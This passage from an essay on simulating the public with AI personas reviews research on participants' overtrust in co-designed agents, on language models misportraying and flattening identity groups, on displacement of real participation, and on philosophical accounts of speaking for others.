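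Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had seen only a few tests, and most ended well because participants could repair the failures. They may have accepted general statements as personal ones, as people do with horoscopes, and felt attached to an agent they had helped to make. Some also seemed to like that the agent sounded more considerate than they had. Four described the agent's answer as better than their own, and some participants changed their minds to match it, so agreement can increase because the person moves towards the agent. Each participant saw only one agent, so none could notice that all 12 agents tended to answer alike.

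The study doesn't show that taking part caused the trust. It had no comparison group of people who received a finished agent they hadn't helped design, and it used one model and a small, deliberately varied sample. Participants also rated their agents without seeing how the agents had answered the final survey. Many had no settled views on energy tariffs, so some disagreements between participants and their agents may reflect people's own changing answers, though the consistent differences are harder to explain this way.

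These results weaken consent even where an organiser takes it seriously. Fell's participants had agreed to 16 statements on topics such as data reuse. They had a month to withdraw from the study and could have their agent's description changed or deleted at any time. Most said they would be comfortable with researchers, companies and government using their agents. The majority wanted to give general consent, hear about each use and be able to opt out. But they hadn't seen how their agents failed on new questions when they gave these answers.

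Fell suggests making an agent's limits clearer, restricting it to matters on which it has agreed well with the person, and presenting it as a well-informed adviser instead of a copy of her. In a simulated consultation, the notice about each new use could include the agent's answer. The person could then correct the answer or refuse to let it be used, though by that point the authority could also just ask her the question.

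## Misrepresentation and the loss of real voices

Fell's participants could see how an agent spoke for them and correct it, but most people whom a simulated public represents never see its answers. Critics' charge that such simulations erase real people combines three harms with different causes. *Misportrayal* occurs when a persona speaks as outsiders imagine a group. *Flattening* is the loss of disagreement within the group. *Displacement* is the shift of money and attention from hearing real people to simulating them. Better models could reduce misportrayal and flattening, but they might increase displacement, because an official who trusts a simulation has less reason to pay for interviews.

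### Insiders, outsiders and personas

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for misportrayal by comparing answers from three sources: members of a group, outsiders imitating them, and language models told to speak as members. The researchers recruited 3,200 participants online in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. For each identity, they collected 100 free-text answers to each question from each source. The models, all from 2023, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna.

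For a question about what it is like to have the identity in American society today, the researchers compared the answers in six ways, from the words used to positions on a five-point scale. This gave 24 comparisons per identity across the four models. The personas' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the count out of 48 was 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and 15 for White people. There was no such effect when the task was to judge or reword a short text.

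When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and gave an opinion on immigration, it mentioned being unable to see "the images of crowds at the border". A sighted writer might well assume that blind people mention their blindness whatever the topic. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training data, which rarely record who wrote a text. Texts that mention a blind person are often by somebody else, so a model given the label "blind" draws on writing about blind people rather than by them. The label "white" has a similar problem because white people seldom mention their own race, while others do.

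Wang told Mother Jones that it was like a film about Black people with only white writers and actors, but in her results Black people were not among the groups misportrayed consistently across all four models. The harm also depends on how much insiders and outsiders differ. Their answers were similar in many cases, and in those cases a persona slightly closer to the outsiders does little harm.

The researchers also tried replacing the label with a name. When a model was given the name "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label of a Black man, it often wrote more like real Black men, though still not fully like them. Llama 2 was an exception, and the change helped less with names typical of White people. Names can't help with identities they don't reveal, such as impaired vision.

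### Groups without disagreement

Flattening was more widespread than misportrayal. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. Personas of non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, as though all non-binary people used "they". One real participant used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who counts as non-binary.

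The researchers tried to increase variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual phrases as people did, but only because its answers had become incoherent. Its answers were still less varied than people's by three other measures.

Some teams give models identities only to get a wider range of ideas, without claiming to represent anyone. Wang and colleagues found that such teams don't need to use race, gender, age or disability. They gave four models demographic identities, personality types, star signs, political leanings or short random biographies, then asked questions such as what harm an app for renting other people's personalities might do. The random biographies tended to produce the widest range of answers in three of the models, although part of GPT-4's score on one measure came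 from repeating details in the biographies.

Demographic labels also produced caricatures. When GPT-4 wrote in the role of a Black woman, it used "Hey girl!", and in the role of a White man, it used "Hey buddy". *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) lists treating identities as fixed types among six fallacies of replacing participants with models. A team looking for overlooked objections to the car ban would do better to describe a persona who works nights and drives an old van than to specify the persona's race.

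### Evidence from newer models

Wang and colleagues expected both faults to persist as long as developers trained models in the same way on the same kind of text. Their forecast has held up well for flattening. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built personas of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as these people. The profile attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in the real answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

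The models seem to give the typical answer for a profile. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer of people with similar attributes, while real respondents' own answers correlated with that average at only 0.44. But a persona's answers correlated with those of the person it copied at just 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. This helps explain how a simulation can do well on averages and still miss the people who differ from their group. Asking the same persona again added little, since the variation between its repeated answers was only 12% of the variation among real people that attributes don't explain.

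In American surveys, personas' opinions on unrelated issues are also too strongly correlated. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports that their answers on such issues, including climate policy and veterans' healthcare, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The ratio was highest for GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three models tested. Within each party, its personas' opinions varied less than half as much as real people's.

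Telling the models to be diverse made one of them, Qwen, less consistent. With this and similar remedies, its personas repeated their own answers only 33 to 59% as reliably as people do over ten days. Giving personas lasting differences in outlook works better. But because the researchers assign these differences at random, they can restore only the amount of disagreement in a group, not its real dissenters' reasons.

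One Reddit comment in the data of Occhipinti and colleagues shows how an average can hide flattening. The comment mocked men who legislate about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and the two groups had the same average. But the men all chose the middle of the scale or the step just below it, whereas two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. When Llama 70B played a woman, it gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to "very offensive". Four women are far too few to represent women in general, but their average rating could not have shown that they disagreed.

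*Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* reports that simulated patients were most reliable for groups whose members gave similar answers and least reliable for groups whose answers varied, the groups on which a hospital most needs to test its leaflets. If models mainly reproduce how educated men who rarely need care understand a text, a hospital could approve a leaflet that confuses its regular patients.

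### What a national average hides

In this invented example, a government asks whether electric cars should make a louder artificial sound at low speed. People with impaired vision make up 3% of adults, and 60% of them support the proposal because they can't hear quiet cars coming. The other 40% oppose it because the noise would drown out the bicycles and crossing signals they listen for when crossing roads. A model that associates blindness with the danger of silent cars represents everyone else accurately but makes every persona with impaired vision a supporter.

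| | Share of adults | Real support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired vision | 3% | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone else | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| All adults | 100% | 50.3% | 51.5% |

The error for people with impaired vision is 40 points, but the national figure is off by only 0.03 × 40, or 1.2 points, which is well within the margin of error of an ordinary poll. In a country with 50 million adults, the simulation would have reversed the opinion of 600,000 people with impaired vision.

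The simulation leaves out these opponents' share of the percentage and also their objection, which points to a different design, such as a sound that becomes softer when several cars are close together. Many of the supporters might have preferred that design too, but no persona with impaired vision proposes it because none of them objects to the loud sound. The government then chooses the loud version, believing that this is what blind people want.

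A small check could have exposed the mistake. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about 30 people with impaired vision, which is enough to show that the 100% figure is wrong. But somebody has to look at this group separately, as Pew and the Korean researchers did for larger groups, and then ask the opponents for their reasons.

### Why a small error can be a serious wrong

In 1988, Native Canadian writers at a book fair in Montreal asked Anne Cameron, a white author, to "move over". Cameron had written first-person accounts of Native women's lives, and the writers told her that her books disempowered Native authors. The philosopher Linda Alcoff begins her 1991 essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* with this case. The complaint would apply even if Cameron's books were accurate, and more accurate books could have left Native women even less room to be heard.

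Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean and how others receive them. When a privileged person speaks for a less privileged group, this often strengthens the hierarchy between them, even if the speaker means well. Wang and colleagues apply this to disability, where others have long spoken for disabled people. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, may press for medical treatment when autistic people want less stigma and better accommodations. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people instead of working with blind people, and using an AI persona with impaired vision continues this practice at lower cost.

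Alcoff doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because those who stay silent can also abandon people who have no platform. She asks people who want to speak for others to examine why they want to, how their position affects what they say, who they are accountable to, and what effects their words will have. A council could ask itself the same questions before it simulates a group. If it could easily invite blind residents to the meeting, it has little reason to use a persona in their place.

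Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a different wrong, *testimonial injustice*, which occurs when a hearer gives somebody's word too little credibility because of prejudice about who she is. This wrongs her as a person who knows things. A jury that dismisses a Black witness out of prejudice wrongs him even if other evidence leads it to the correct verdict, so the size of the final error doesn't measure the wrong. Fricker also describes a form in which prejudice keeps people from asking for somebody's testimony.

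Simulating a public does not always involve this injustice. A council that simulates all its residents to save money need not be prejudiced against any of them. Fricker's account fits better if the council interviews shop owners in person but uses personas in place of disabled residents. It also fits if a blind resident who knows the street from experience objects to the louder cars, and an official finds her less credible and dismisses her because the simulated blind residents all favoured them.

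The model itself may contribute to the prejudice. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups on common stereotypes. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. These ratings only show how models describe groups, but a model may well draw on the same associations when it speaks as a member of one.

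In *Justice After Identity*, W. Russell Neuman considers the more hopeful possibility that a language model might judge questions of justice from a "view from everywhere" that no single person can reach. The model has no class, race or childhood of its own, but it has learned from the words of people with many different lives. Neuman doesn't extend this hope to personas that stand in for people. A model told to be a poor woman, he notes, doesn't become vulnerable to eviction. It may copy a group's vocabulary, or even its average attitudes, without reproducing how its members weigh conflicting interests and disagree with one another. He would take personas seriously as simulations of moral reasoning only if they reproduced this weighing and disagreement. He proposes testing for this with personas that have mixed loyalties, such as poor conservatives or religious progressives.

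Even a persona that passed this test would lack what Neuman calls political standing, so the objection about legitimacy would remain. The loss of real voices is worse when the persona also misrepresents the group it stands in for.

### Has simulation displaced real participation?

The strongest warnings about displacement come from product design, where teams have long used fictional users to keep customers in mind. Muller and Seaborn, in *Stepford Twins and Potemkin Engineering*, compare AI personas to the fake villages, with actors as villagers, that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built and moved along Catherine the Great's route. Designers can similarly move a persona from project to project, spreading the same distortions with each reuse. The paper also compares personas to the obedient robots that men substitute for their wives in Ira Levin's novel *The Stepford Wives*. Designers build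 their own simulated users, so these users seldom surprise them.

Muller and Seaborn expect two losses. Time spent on personas may take resources away from research with real users, and people who would have been paid to participate lose that income. The criticism about surprise is weaker when personas draw on real interviews, as they do in Singapore's Echo, because the interviews can contain things the designers didn't expect. The worry about resources still applies to Echo.

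The paper is a short critique without data, so it can support a prediction that participation will shrink, but not a finding that it has. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) makes a similar argument about research. Drawing on work by Messeri and Crockett, it argues that AI substitutes for participants reproduce the biases of overrepresented populations and disadvantage studies of marginalised people. Pereira and Xing's claim that organisations will hold fewer interviews is also a forecast, and the Rotterdam civil servants only feared that colleagues would stop visiting neighbourhoods.

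To measure displacement, researchers could compare similar councils before and after some of them start using personas. They would need to count the interviews, meetings and payments to participants, and record which groups took part. A council might hold as many meetings as before but stop sending staff to neighbourhoods with low turnout because personas now seem to cover them, and total numbers alone might not show this.

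Whether a simulation displaces real people also depends on what would have happened without it. A council that has no money for interviews displaces no one by testing a leaflet on personas. But if a council cancels planned interviews with 30 blind residents and uses personas instead, it displaces 30 people, however good the simulation is. Councils can guard against this by setting their budget for real participation before they see any simulated results, and by spending what they save elsewhere on reaching more people.

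Participants may sometimes benefit from being replaced by models. Wang and colleagues accept that a team might reasonably use models to spare people distressing work, such as rating a long series of abusive messages. Those people may still prefer to take part, and the team can ask them.

### When a simulation can add a voice

Defenders of simulation can reply that a model may represent a group better than a handful of real people do. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 members of the target group said whether they found it toxic. Models and other people then estimated the percentage of the group that would find it toxic. One estimate from a model was more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group, and about as accurate as the average of three to five members'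 own toxicity judgments.

Simple arithmetic makes this result less surprising. If a group is split 60 to 40, estimating the split by asking one random member has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model whose estimate is always 25 points off has a squared error of 0.0625, so it does about as well as asking four people. Such a model would still be useless for deciding whether most of the group supports a policy.

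How the question is asked also matters. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of a group holds a view, whereas a persona speaks as one member. A percentage can show disagreement within the group, and nobody will mistake it for a blind person's testimony. The researchers warn that real people are still indispensable for rare or very specific groups and wherever participation itself matters. Their method also doesn't show why members hold a view.

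Another reply is that simulation can raise views that nobody in a discussion holds. If ten sighted officials discuss electric cars, even a crude persona might remind them that blind people listen for traffic when they cross the road. Neuman likewise suggests that policymakers could use validated simulations to anticipate objections and make sure a discussion includes neglected arguments. A stereotype can sometimes be enough, because it only has to prompt the officials to contact someone who knows more. The risk is that they feel they have already heard from blind people and don't contact any.

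Simulation could also help a council decide where to spend a small outreach budget. Suppose it can afford to visit only five groups about the louder cars. Personas might suggest blind pedestrians, night-shift workers who sleep during the day, and parents of noise-sensitive children, and staff could then call an association for each. A wrong suggestion would waste only a phone call. But the council shouldn't use personas to remove groups from its list, even when a group's personas all agree, since flattening also produces agreement.
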